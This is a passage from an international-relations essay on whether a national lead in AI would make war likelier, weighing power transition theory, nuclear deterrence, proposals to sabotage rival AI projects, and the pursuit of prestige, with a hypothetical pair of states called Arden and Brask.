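### The same lead in different hands

Suppose Arden, the invented AI leader, was already the dominant state before AI gave it a further advantage, much like the United States in late 2026. Or suppose Brask built the existing order and Arden is the challenger, as China would be if it took the lead in AI. The theories make different predictions for these two cases, even though the technology is the same.

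| Theory | Arden was already dominant | Arden was the challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Power transition | The gap widens and war becomes less likely | Arden approaches Brask's strength, and war becomes likelier if Arden is dissatisfied |
| Balance of power | Power becomes more concentrated and Arden is likelier to attack | Power evens out and war becomes less likely, until Arden is well ahead |
| Copeland | Arden has no reason to attack unless it expects to lose its lead | Arden waits, and Brask may attack because it is declining |

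Power transition theorists and balance-of-power theorists make opposite predictions about war when one state is already dominant, as Arden is, and the tests favour power transition theory. For Copeland, the risk depends on what Arden's government expects to happen next. If it expects Brask to catch up and then overtake it, a wide lead today is no assurance of peace. He also allows that Brask might attack from second place if it sees itself falling hopelessly behind.

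If Arden is the challenger, the main disagreement is over who would start the war. Tammen and colleagues doubted that a dominant state would start a preventive war, because breaking its own rules would unsettle its allies. Levy questions why allies who like the existing order would object more to a broken rule than to a new dominant state. He also suspects that in the nuclear age the physical destruction from such a war would matter far more than the diplomatic damage. That seems right, and it means Brask would hold back mainly because Arden has nuclear weapons.

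The three theories are about war between great powers, so they give little guidance on whether a state with a secure lead would leave small countries alone.

It also assumes that AI adds to a state's strength as a new class of missile would. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026), a preprint posted in August on the American Political Science Association's server, argues that this assumption is wrong. Power transition theorists measure strength by what produces it: a country's population, economic output and government's ability to use resources. AI acts on all of these, so it can change how quickly a country rises as well as how strong it is. The argument is conceptual, and the preprint doesn't estimate when one country would overtake another.

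Advanced AI would probably matter most to power transition theory by speeding up shifts in power. Of the theory's three components of national power (population, economic productivity and political capacity), population has changed most slowly, which is one reason power transitions took decades and governments could see them coming. If AI systems can do the work of millions of people, a country could in effect add to its workforce as fast as it can build data centres and power stations. A shift that used to take thirty years might take five. A challenger that rose this fast would spend less time near parity, which Organski's followers might welcome because they think war is most likely then, but the dominant state would face the kind of sudden loss of power that Copeland thinks leads to preventive war.

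### How quickly rivals catch up

The predictions therefore depend on how large the lead is and how long it lasts. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) makes the case for a short lead. Private companies do most of the research, and the methods that tag holiday photographs can also tag drone video, so he thought military uses might spread as widely as steel and chemicals did in the late nineteenth century. He wrote that a lead would last longer if the systems came out of purely military research, which rivals would find harder to imitate, or if computing cost so much that only the richest companies and countries could afford it.

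The cost has since become enormous, yet Chinese companies have stayed within months of the leaders. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, attributes this to distillation, which means training a model on a better model's outputs and works even if the better model's inner workings are secret. He cites an early example from 2023, when Stanford researchers spent $600 on a model derived from Meta's Llama, which had cost $82,000 to train. He also notes that the 2.7% gap in Stanford's AI Index, which comes from the Arena leaderboard, was 17% in 2023.

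That fall probably overstates how much the lead has shrunk. Arena ranks models by which answers people prefer, and most users would not notice if one of two models were much better at designing a torpedo. The estimates in months show less change. Distillation can help a rival match a released model sooner, but a rival can't use it to copy a model that the leader keeps to itself. Elbaum's proposed remedy takes advantage of this limit by having the Pentagon station staff inside the leading companies and, when they see a breakthrough coming, arrange a period of exclusive access before the public release.

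Espionage could defeat that plan, since a country that stole the model itself wouldn't have to wait for a release. It would still need enough chips to run the model at scale and engineers able to improve it.

Slow adoption by armed forces also erodes a lead. Horowitz lists several obstacles to adoption, including the threat that a new technology can pose to powerful insiders such as fighter pilots. Suppose Arden builds a model nine months before Brask but needs 36 months to get it into its forces. If Brask needs only 24, it will field its model three months before Arden does.

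### Whether a lead could grow

The argument for a lasting lead is that AI can speed up AI research. Companies already use their models to write code and run experiments. If better models speed up work on the next ones, whoever is ahead benefits first.

When AI speeds up AI research, the leader's advantage in ability can grow even if its lead in time stays the same. Suppose Arden and Brask both improve their AI by one unit a month, and Arden is nine months, and so nine units, ahead. Arden then reaches a level at which its AI doubles the speed of its research. It gains 18 units in the nine months that Brask needs to reach the same level. Brask then speeds up too, so it stays nine months behind, but the gap has grown from nine units to 18. If research keeps accelerating, the same nine months will represent an ever larger difference in ability.

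So a military advantage can grow even if the lag in months holds steady, as measurements show it roughly has. The lag itself would lengthen only if Arden had something that Brask couldn't reproduce on reaching the same level, such as many more chips for experiments or a way to stop distillation. The gap could also shrink again if the leader's progress slowed first, because ideas became harder to find or factories couldn't supply enough chips.

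Even a large lead in AI may help less in battle than it appears to. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that the more intelligent side still has to gamble against opponents who adapt. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 was brilliant, but if the Allies had noticed the main attack sooner and sent troops towards the Ardennes, they could have encircled the German army. An AGI might have found the best gamble available and still lost. In Ukraine, each side has answered the other's drones with jamming and simple nets. Modern firepower destroys equipment quickly, so an army run by AGI would be limited by how fast its factories could replace losses. Weisiger expects such an army to crush unprepared opponents but to gain much less against an advanced one.

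His case is persuasive for an AGI that directs today's weapons. It is weaker for an AGI that keeps inventing new weapons, because the defender would have to find countermeasures at the same speed without the same help. He thinks AGI could most plausibly outperform people at cyberattack, but he expects networks with no outside connection to remain safe. That protection has failed at least once against human attackers, when the Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges on such a network around 2010.

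Weisiger concludes that military AI will destabilise politics only if leaders believe exaggerated claims about it. That is a large exception, because governments will act on their own forecasts of how long a lead will last, and public measurements are consistent with very different forecasts. If the leading state expects its rival to overtake it, and the rival expects to fall behind for good, both may want to fight in the same year. Chan similarly worries that officials who keep hearing that power transitions are dangerous may treat a transition as a threat and so help to cause a war.

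## Nuclear deterrence: whether AI could make attacking a major power pay

Most of the great-power wars behind these theories took place before nuclear weapons existed, when a state that won the battles could usually occupy its enemy. A nuclear power can destroy an opponent's cities even while its own army is losing. Winning on the battlefield therefore no longer makes it safe to conquer such a state, which is the main reason to doubt that a state with an AI lead would attack a major power. This reason holds only while the victim can still retaliate, so the likelihood of an attack depends heavily on whether AI could take that ability away.

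### Why winning battles is not enough

James Fearon, who built the 1995 bargaining model, uses the example of North Korea in his chapter of the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, 7% of America's and 2% of China's. Before nuclear weapons existed, he argues, such a country would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Its nuclear weapons now let it deter an invasion without an ally. The United States has thousands more warheads, yet it hasn't been able to stop the Kim government from developing its own.

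The example is weaker evidence for nuclear deterrence than it seems, because nobody invaded North Korea between the 1953 armistice and its first nuclear test in 2006 either. China was its ally, and Fearon himself notes that Seoul is dangerously close to the North's conventional missiles. The case is better evidence that a huge advantage in arms and wealth doesn't bring obedience.

Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the prize. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent.

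Suppose Arden demands a border province from Brask, and both have nuclear weapons. The province is worth 10 to Arden and 110 to Brask, and a nuclear war would cost each of them 990. Standing firm is better for Arden than backing down only if the chance of nuclear war is below 1% (10 ÷ 1,000). For Brask, the limit is 10% (110 ÷ 1,100). If both know this, Arden gives up first, however good its drones are. If they were arguing over a reef worth 10 to Arden and 5 to Brask, Arden would win.

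Nuclear weapons protect what a state cares about most, but nuclear powers can still fight over lesser interests. In May 2025 Indian aircraft struck deep inside Pakistan during a conflict that lasted days. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) lists this rare clash between nuclear powers among the signs of growing nuclear risk.

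An AI lead changes Arden's bid for the province only if it reduces what Arden would lose in a nuclear war. If AI cut that loss from 990 to 90, Arden would accept a risk of up to 10%, the same as Brask would. Arden could therefore gain bargaining power well before it could disarm Brask completely. But its losses wouldn't fall in proportion to the number of warheads it stopped. If Brask had 600 warheads and Arden stopped nine in ten, 60 would still get through, enough to destroy most of a country's large cities.

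### The case that AI could break deterrence

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said a state can defeat a rival's second-strike capability in three ways. It can destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to launch, or build defences that stop the missiles.

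Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence would let a state overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he imagines billions of automated scientists doing decades of weapons research in a few years. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones would sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each missile left. He compares this advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which was some 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in technology and defeated its army in a 100-hour ground war. In that war, 292 coalition troops and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He thinks a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence would bring complete dominance, and that months might be enough if AI improved itself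 very quickly.

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War supports only the part of the argument about conventional armies. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" might have a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's critical infrastructure, or a new generation of drones. It could subdue its adversaries in many ways but would still face nuclear retaliation. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would have removed that threat too, perhaps by detecting submarines throughout the oceans, tracking every mobile launcher or building a nearly perfect missile shield.

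Only a strategic monopoly is a decisive advantage over a nuclear power. With subnuclear dominance, Arden would win any battle for the province but couldn't safely start one. Even its cyberweapon would be risky to use, because a government that lost its power grid and communications might conclude its survival was at stake and threaten nuclear war.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) give two conditions for a decisive advantage from superintelligence. The leap in military strength must come too fast for other states to match or interrupt it, and it must undermine nuclear retaliation. They assume both conditions for the sake of argument and don't try to show that either is likely.

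*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most concrete recent case. Pimpale argues that disarming a nuclear power has always been physically possible but far too expensive. He measures this with the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of neutralising it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. If AI did most of the design, testing and paperwork, the interceptor might cost $100,000, and the state leading in AI could outbuild its rival. He thinks this could happen by the mid-2030s.

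The leading state would then launch a large fleet of radar satellites, which can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, and laser satellites, which in clear weather might detect a submarine within 200 metres of the surface. Once a satellite had found a submarine, underwater drones would follow it. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down any missiles that survived the first strike. Pimpale also expects accurate low-yield warheads to cut deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands, which could weaken the moral taboo against launching one.

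Pimpale's own figures suggest smaller savings. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he cites, making and launching the products takes 31% to 51% of spending, and the rest goes on research and overheads. If AI made all the research and overheads free, a $10 million interceptor would still cost $3 million to $5 million, which is more than the $1 million missile. To reach a tenfold saving, production costs would have to fall by 70% to 80% as well. Pimpale's partial answer is that much of the price of components also covers research and testing. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 and contain parts worth a few thousand. A rich state might also accept spending more on interceptors than a poor one spends on missiles. Winter-Levy puts the American economy at about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States couldn't outspend China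 like that.

### Fearon's reply

Before discussing weapons, Fearon objects to how people argue about superintelligence. He compares it to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they play. Someone suggests that AI could hack a country's launch system, and is told that the system can be disconnected from outside networks. They reply that AI will brainwash or blackmail the people who run the system. Fearon argues that if AI can do anything physics allows, no defence is possible, and the only rational policy is to destroy all AI research everywhere. Racing to develop such an AI first would make little sense either, because nobody could safely trust their own government with such powers.

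He therefore looks for things that even a superintelligence couldn't do. It couldn't predict which plan a general would choose by tossing a coin in private, at least until the order went out. It also couldn't forecast the result of a process with too many interacting parts and too little information.

In a disarming strike, the attacker has to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at the same moment. Thousands of steps have to go right in an operation that nobody can try out beforehand. Suppose Arden attacks Brask, which has 110 submarines and mobile launchers, and has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, Arden destroys them all only about a third of the time. To be 99% sure of destroying them all, it would need a 99.991% chance against each. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, so a single miss could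 be a catastrophe. The chances wouldn't be independent, since one hidden flaw in Arden's software could make it miss many targets at once. Arden couldn't calculate the true odds, and Fearon thinks few leaders would see enough benefit in such a strike to justify the gamble.

The defender can also make the task harder. Fearon, Lalwani and Winter-Levy suggest most of the countermeasures below.

| Target | How AI might help the attacker | What the defender could do |
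|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Combine sonar, satellite and magnetic data; follow submarines with underwater drones | Play recorded submarine noise from decoys, jam sensors, patrol in defended home waters or large lakes |
| Mobile launchers | Track them continuously from space and with drones | Move often, use tunnels, netting and decoys |
| Command networks | Find software flaws, delay or confuse warnings and orders | Cut outside connections, use strong encryption and printed random codes |
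| Missiles in flight | Build cheap interceptors in very large numbers | Use decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably |

Disabling a command network would work only for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the network recovered. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't end the danger, because nuclear weapons can be delivered in other ways. Russia has worked on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross oceans on its own, apparently in part because it feared American missile defence. Fearon adds that smugglers bring large quantities of drugs into well-guarded countries, and that a government could smuggle in small nuclear devices the same way and leave them there.

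Edward Geist's objection concerns sensor fusion, which means combining readings from many instruments into one picture of where everything is. According to Fearon, Geist argues that results in theoretical computer science show no computer could do this well enough for a disarming strike. Karadeniz (2025), reviewing Geist's 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, explains that targets can keep exploiting ambiguity, movement and complicated surroundings even as sensors improve.

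Geist also expects AI to be good at deception, and he calls systems built for this "fog-of-war machines". Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts this idea with the fears of Hendrycks and colleagues. But they too list a fog-of-war machine among possible superweapons, because an attacker could use one to hide its intentions. Deception would probably help the defender more, because the defender only has to keep a few weapons hidden, while the attacker has to find all of them.

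### Where each argument is weakest

Fearon's argument is weakest on timing. Governments have to build, hide or practise nearly all of his countermeasures, and a laggard would have to do this without the AI its opponent has. Submarines have been vulnerable before. Winter-Levy says the US Navy was at times quite good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, when they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The United States didn't attack, but it would also have had to destroy the Soviet missiles on land.

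Some of the countermeasures are dangerous too. If Arden found one of Brask's bombs hidden in a warehouse in Arden's capital, the discovery could start a war. Fearon accepts that efforts to restore deterrence may bring new risks.

His point about testing is strong but incomplete. Arden couldn't rehearse sinking all of Brask's submarines within the same few minutes, but it could follow them for a year and check its tracking when they came back to port. Geist's mathematical argument is also incomplete, because proofs that a problem is intractable usually concern exact answers to the hardest cases. An attacker with better sensors would face an easier problem and might settle for an approximation, though it would have to be almost perfect.

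The case for a decisive advantage is weakest where it assumes that the rival won't respond. Pimpale's satellites and interceptors would take years to build, in plain view, and he says that rivals would enlarge their arsenals and contest the leader's systems in space. He doubts they could afford to keep up, but that depends on the tenfold saving. If the leader's AI is only months ahead, as it is now, the rival has a good chance of having similar AI before the project is finished.

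The Calvinball charge is fair against Aschenbrenner's suggestion that AI might find a way to switch off every nuclear weapon remotely, but unfair to Pimpale, because others can check his claims about costs and sensors. Fearon sometimes relies on future inventions himself. For example, he writes that he would be surprised if nobody found clever ways to make military communications impenetrable.

The AI lead the United States has in late 2026 gives it no decisive advantage over China or Russia, but a lead of several years might, if combined with an industrial boom to turn designs into hardware. States with small arsenals, such as North Korea, would probably lose their deterrent first.

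### When governments believe it anyway

In the same collection as Fearon, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that what leaders believe about AGI matters more to peace than how close AGI is. The collection's editors apply this to a disarming strike, fear of which could provoke a preventive attack even if the strike were technically impossible. Mueller compares Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the race to AGI with Japan's leaders in 1941, who started a disastrous war out of desperation. He still expects deterrence to hold in most cases, because leaders dislike knowingly taking large risks. He advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI will do for its armed forces, but notes that companies looking for investors have every reason to oversell it.

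There is some evidence that China's military researchers fear American AI could help find and destroy China's missiles. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a November 2026 New York Times report on more than 100 recent Chinese studies, many of which raised this concern. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that the United States could cut its nuclear decision-making time from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. China has about 620 warheads and may have about 1,000 by 2030, while the United States and Russia each have around 1,800 deployed.

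These studies are not government decisions, and military researchers everywhere have reason to emphasise threats. China's visible response so far looks more like Fearon's countermeasures than like preparation for a preventive attack. It has built about 320 silos in its northern deserts, and in July it test-launched a long-range missile from a submarine. AI is unlikely to be the main reason for this, and Perry World House says that China's motives for expanding its arsenal remain uncertain. The war in Ukraine and Washington's worry about China's expansion helped block a successor to New START, which limited American and Russian strategic weapons until it expired in February 2026. The United States is also working on a national missile shield called Golden Dome, and each side can see the other's precautions as preparation for an attack.

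Fear could also lead a government to trust machines too much. Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways in its nuclear forces. A state that expects to lose its weapons in the first minutes of a war may want software to detect the attack, or even to start the response. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for a similar purpose. By most accounts, it would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the general staff.

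In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a malfunction. Horowitz worries that someone in Petrov's position today might defer to an AI system that seemed more reliable. He expects the danger to be greatest early on, when people think a technology works better than it does, and he thinks North Korea and Pakistan may be more tempted to rely on such systems than states with safer arsenals. He also gives reasons for calm. Armed forces want weapons that work and they can control, and in 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. He says there isn't yet enough evidence to test the theory.

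If he is right, an AI lead could cause a nuclear war that neither government planned or wanted. The lagging state would only have to shorten its decision time and then receive a false alarm. In September 2026 a group of American and Chinese security experts warned of a related danger. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have minutes to judge whether the other government had ordered it (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026).

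### Deterring a bid for monopoly with sabotage

Katzke and Futerman argue that the fear of losing deterrence is a reason for the United States not to race for superintelligence. If superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, China and Russia have reason to attack the American project before it succeeds, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited conventional strike. The United States could avoid this only if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, couldn't see how close it was, or thought they might win the race themselves. If superintelligence wouldn't bring such an advantage, there is much less reason to race.

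They conclude that the great powers should agree not to build superintelligence and should verify the agreement. In their model, each side prefers mutual restraint to racing alone, but would rather race than be the only one to hold back. For example, mutual restraint might be worth 10 to each state, a race 1 to each, and racing alone 2 to the state that races and 0 to the other. A state should then hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will is greater than one in nine. That result depends on the low value of racing alone. A government that expected to control superintelligence safely and escape attack might value racing alone at more than 10, and would then race even if it were sure that its rival wouldn't.

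Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states would keep such an agreement without a threat of force. They propose relying on the fear itself, in a system they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Any state that tries to gain a strategic monopoly should expect its rivals to wreck the project. The rivals would begin by spying, then move to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model's training data. If that failed, they could launch an open cyberattack on the data centre's power supply or cooling, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. Since each side knows this, neither makes the attempt. The paper describes this as the current situation and recommends that governments keep it stable by making clear in advance which actions would bring which response, putting data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections that distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial one.

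Pimpale objects that sabotage works only early, because a leader with a large lead has already trained the AI it needs. A rival therefore has to act before it can be sure of the threat. Mueller points out that the American AI industry is large, spread out and privately owned, so it would be hard to cripple and hard to keep vulnerable on purpose. China might also prefer copying American models to attacking data centres. Bombing the data centres could start the war that the system is meant to prevent.

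The paper addresses some of these points. A state might try to protect its project by burying it, but an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build, cost hundreds of billions of dollars and still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. Rivals could sabotage it during construction or threaten something else the state values. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary, because cyberattacks would work with less risk of escalation. They also see the standoff as a temporary way to gain time for inspections and agreements.

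These answers make a stronger case that sabotage is possible than that it would deter. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, yet the easiest methods work because the victim can't tell an attack from an ordinary technical failure. A victim that doesn't know it has been attacked learns nothing about the consequences of continuing. Sabotage also does less lasting damage than nuclear retaliation. A ruined training run might delay a project by a few months, so the rival would have to keep finding new ways in. The threat is still fairly believable, because a state losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI programme to stop the leader's.

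### States without nuclear weapons

Nuclear deterrence protects only the nine nuclear-armed countries and the allies they are willing to defend. Against any other country, the state leading in military AI would need only dominance below the nuclear level. Fearon accepts that an early user of AGI might seize territory from a non-nuclear state, or take land that a nuclear power doesn't consider vital. He mentions Azerbaijan, whose early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh.

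Fearon doesn't think conquest would become easy. Better surveillance and targeting should favour the defender once both sides have them, since an attacker has to cross open ground. Fear of hidden cyber intrusions could also make governments less willing to begin any complicated operation. But these effects weaken when only one side has the technology, as is normally the case when a leading AI power confronts a small country. Fearon thinks the leading power could gain a great deal, at least for a while, if it could disable the defender's communications and keep its own working.

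A nuclear ally offers some protection, but it would have to risk nuclear war on another country's behalf, and it may care less about the outcome than the country under attack. In March 2026, President Macron tried to reassure France's neighbours by announcing a larger arsenal and a policy of "forward deterrence" for other European states. As AI makes conventional defence less reliable, a country without such an ally has a strong reason to build its own nuclear weapons. A leading state that expected this would have a reason to attack before those weapons were ready.

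## Prestige: why states seek it and when it leads to fighting

A state could gain a good deal from an AI lead without attacking or threatening anyone, because other governments might give way to a country they believed was far ahead. The political scientist Robert Gilpin defined prestige as a reputation for power, above all military power. In the *Introduction* to *Fighting for Status*, Renshon (2017) borrows Gilpin's phrase for it, the "everyday currency of international relations". Gilpin compared prestige to authority inside a country. People usually obey a police officer without a struggle because they know how the struggle would end, and weak states often yield to strong ones for the same reason.

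Gilpin also thought that states earn this reputation mainly by winning wars. If he was right, seeking prestige is a poor alternative to war, because a state that had just taken the lead in military AI, and that nobody had seen fight, might need a victory before others deferred to it.

### What prestige gives a state

*Reputation and Status as Motives for War* (Dafoe, Renshon and Huth, 2014) describes many disputes between states as contests of expectations. If Arden, the fictional state leading in AI, can convince Brask that it will stand firm, Brask backs down. A recognised rank helps Arden because both governments already know which of them other states expect to yield.

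Prestige also attracts allies, since governments often back the side they expect others to back. It can give a state a say over rules, and a state with a formal position, such as a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, can keep it even as its prestige fades.

Rulers also use foreign admiration to win support at home. The Yongle emperor of China took the throne from his nephew in 1402, and three years later he sent the first of several huge fleets to the Indian Ocean, with about 26,000 soldiers and officers. The fleets mostly won foreign rulers' homage with gifts, though they sometimes used force, and they enrolled as many as 48 states as tributaries. They brought back ambassadors, as well as giraffes that the court presented as mythical beasts that appeared only under a great ruler. The fleets did nothing to protect China's northern border from nomads, and they cost far more than trade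 could justify. The voyages ended for good nine years after the emperor's death. The evidence about his motives is circumstantial, but a usurper's need to look legitimate explains the timing better than commerce or defence does.

The political scientist Jonathan Mercer doubts that prestige brings such rewards. He argues that leaders mistake their own pride for other countries' admiration. Even if he is right, the search for prestige could cause wars, because governments act on what they think prestige is worth. In 1952 British officials argued for keeping the Falkland Islands because giving them up would cost Britain prestige "wholly out of proportion" to the money saved. Argentina invaded thirty years later, and Britain fought to get the islands back.

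### How states try to rise in rank

Deborah Larson and Alexei Shevchenko describe three ways for a state to improve its status, drawing on psychologists' work on people who belong to low-ranked groups. In social mobility, a state adopts the rules of a higher-ranked group to join it, as eastern European countries did with NATO and the European Union after the Cold War. In social competition, it tries to beat the leading state at whatever others admire that state for, as Germany did when it built battleships to rival Britain's. In social creativity, it seeks admiration for something different. Larson and Shevchenko see Mikhail Gorbachev's "new thinking" of the late 1980s as an attempt to make the Soviet Union great through diplomacy and ideas instead of arms.

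A country that is behind in AI could accept the leader's rules, race to build a better model, or gain prestige by supplying cheap models to poorer countries. Only the race is likely to bring it close to war with the leader. The theory is less useful for forecasting because, as Dafoe and colleagues note, researchers have struggled to explain which strategy a given state will choose.

Lilach Gilady's *The Price of Prestige* (2018) explains why displays of rank are so often expensive. It applies to states the idea of conspicuous consumption, which is spending meant to impress onlookers. Most countries cannot afford a big scientific project, so completing one is believable evidence of rank. Frontier AI also provides such evidence as long as few countries can afford to train a leading model. It would stop doing so if rivals could copy the result for a small fraction of the price, which distillation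 already allows them to do in part.

### Whether states fight over status

In *Status Deficits and War* (2016), Renshon tested statistically whether states that get less respect than they expect are more likely to fight. Nobody can observe status directly, so he measured it from the diplomats that countries send one another, giving more weight to those from high-ranking countries. In 1817, for example, receiving a British diplomat counted for more than receiving a Swedish one. He also used an algorithm to sort countries into communities whose members compare themselves with each other.

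A state has a status deficit if it receives less recognition than its power would lead it to expect. If Brask were the third strongest country in its community but came eighth in recognition, it would have a large deficit. Renshon found that states with deficits were significantly more likely to start wars and smaller armed disputes, and that deficits within a state's own community were especially important. Starting a conflict also seemed to raise a state's status over the next five and ten years. *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 23* (Levy, Barnhart and colleagues, 2019), a discussion of Renshon's book, reports that states that started a conflict and won gained only moderately more status than states that merely started one.

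On this evidence, a country whose strength had outgrown its recognition would be more dangerous with an AI lead than a state already at the top. Taking the lead would make a challenger stronger at once, but other governments might take years to treat it differently, so its success would create a gap between its strength and its recognition.

Two criticisms give good reason to be cautious about these results. Robert Trager, another contributor to the roundtable, points out that a state with a status deficit is by definition strong for its status. The finding that such states pick on relatively weak opponents may therefore reflect their power more than resentment. Ward (2020), in *Status from fighting*, argues that the apparent gain in status from fighting comes from a statistical error. Strong countries fight more and attract more diplomats, so the analysis has to allow for strength. The usual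 method assumes that each extra unit of strength changes a country's diplomatic rank by the same amount. Ward found that it doesn't, and once he allowed for this, the status gain from starting a dispute disappeared and the gain from winning one shrank.

Ward's correction concerns what states gain by fighting. It doesn't address whether states with status deficits start more conflicts, and governments may start them because they wrongly expect to win respect.

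Røren, in *The Belligerent Bear*, argues that whether using force brings a state prestige depends on whose respect it wants. He read American opinion pieces about the great powers from 2010 to 2019. Before 2014 the writers treated Russia as a fallen superpower. When it annexed Crimea that year, they condemned it but also began to describe it as a rival on a level with China and the United States. The Group of Eight, a club of rich countries, excluded Russia over the annexation, while Russia's position on the UN Security Council didn't change. Commentators in one country are a narrow sample. They also feared Russia more than they admired it, but fear is enough for prestige as Gilpin defines it.

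Reaching the top may not satisfy a state either. In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow (2010) identifies the most aggressive states as rising powers that want recognition and dominant powers that want still more, such as France under Louis XIV and Napoleon. But William Wohlforth argues that states compete hardest over rank when the ranking is unclear, as tends to happen when there are several great powers. If so, a wide and obvious AI lead would cause less conflict over status than a narrow one that both sides could claim.

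An experiment can help identify causes because the researcher decides who feels threatened. For *Losing Face and Sinking Costs*, Renshon (2015) recruited 77 senior officials and officers from a Harvard course and 64 other adults of similar background. He asked some to write about a situation in which they might lose status at work, and others to write about gaining status or an ordinary day. Everyone then played a game in which they started with half an island and 100 soldiers worth ten cents each. On each turn, a player could stop and keep the cash value of their remaining soldiers, or spend up to 15 soldiers trying to capture the rest of the island and win $200. Renshon designed the game so that every player steadily lost ground, and nobody won the prize.

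Players who had written about losing status spent more soldiers on average, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Among these players, those with little authority in daily life wasted more soldiers than those with a lot. Authority made no detectable difference to players who had written about an ordinary day. This result comes from dividing 141 people into small groups, and it concerns persisting in a losing fight rather than starting one. Still, it suggests that a leader who feels powerful can ignore a slight more easily than one who already feels weak.

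Joslyn Barnhart gives more weight to anger, arguing that states are particularly likely to compete for status after a public humiliation. Her work covers humiliated states that target a country uninvolved in the insult. France, for example, lost a war to Prussia in 1871 and took Tunisia ten years later, when colonies were a mark of a great power. A government humiliated in the AI race might likewise use its existing weapons against a weak neighbour, which would be much safer than attacking the AI leader.

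Competition for status can also stop short of war. Germany provoked crises over Morocco in 1905 and 1911, although it had little material interest in the territory. Barnhart argues that it wanted Britain and France to treat it as a world power. It threatened war and sent a gunboat, but it didn't fight. By 1912 it had given up its naval race with Britain and shifted money back to the army. Jack Levy suggests that Germany in these years could be an example of a great power unwilling to fight for status.

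### Telling prestige from security

Scholars still disagree about whether status or security motivated Russia's leaders in the crisis that led to the First World War. On 24 July 1914 the foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, warned his colleagues that if Russia abandoned Serbia, others would consider it a decadent state and a second-rank power. Renshon concludes that Russia's leaders cared mostly about status. Levy disagrees, pointing out that when Sazonov reported to the tsar the next day, he said little about status and stressed the danger of Austria dominating the Balkans. The two motives are hard to separate because a country that looks weak may face more demands, so a minister who defends its prestige may also be defending its security.

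The motive behind a weapon can be as unclear as the motive behind a speech. In 2018 Putin unveiled a nuclear-powered torpedo and a nuclear-powered cruise missile. One explanation for the torpedo is that Russia feared American missile defence. In the roundtable, Barry O'Neill says he thinks the weapons probably appealed to Putin for their prestige, because Russia could already destroy the United States after absorbing a first strike.

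Researchers have tried several ways around the problem. One is to compare leaders who face similar dangers but probably differ in how much they care about honour. Dafoe and Devin Caughey compared American presidents from the South, where they argue a culture of honour prevailed, with other presidents. The results fitted their prediction that Southern presidents would use force more readily and fight longer disputes. Researchers have also run experiments, in which Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang found strong evidence that people respond to provocation, but only suggestive evidence that honour, vengeance and reputation explain why. Historians can also check whether leaders gave the same reasons in private as in public, and whether they paid for something that had no military use.

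Dafoe, Renshon and Huth think it is largely futile to argue over whether leaders want status for its own sake or for what it brings, because the two motives are so entangled. The difference still matters to a government facing a state that leads in AI, because a state that wants recognition might settle for a prominent role in writing the rules, while one that fears attack would want limits on its rival's weapons.

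### Apollo

The American moon programme is the clearest case of a government using technology to gain prestige. On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth. In American government polls reported that October, 78% of people in Britain thought the Soviet Union was ahead in space and 7% thought the United States was. In France the figures were 80% and 2%. President Kennedy's administration worried that poorer countries would side with the Soviet Union, and that even West Germany and Italy might become neutral.

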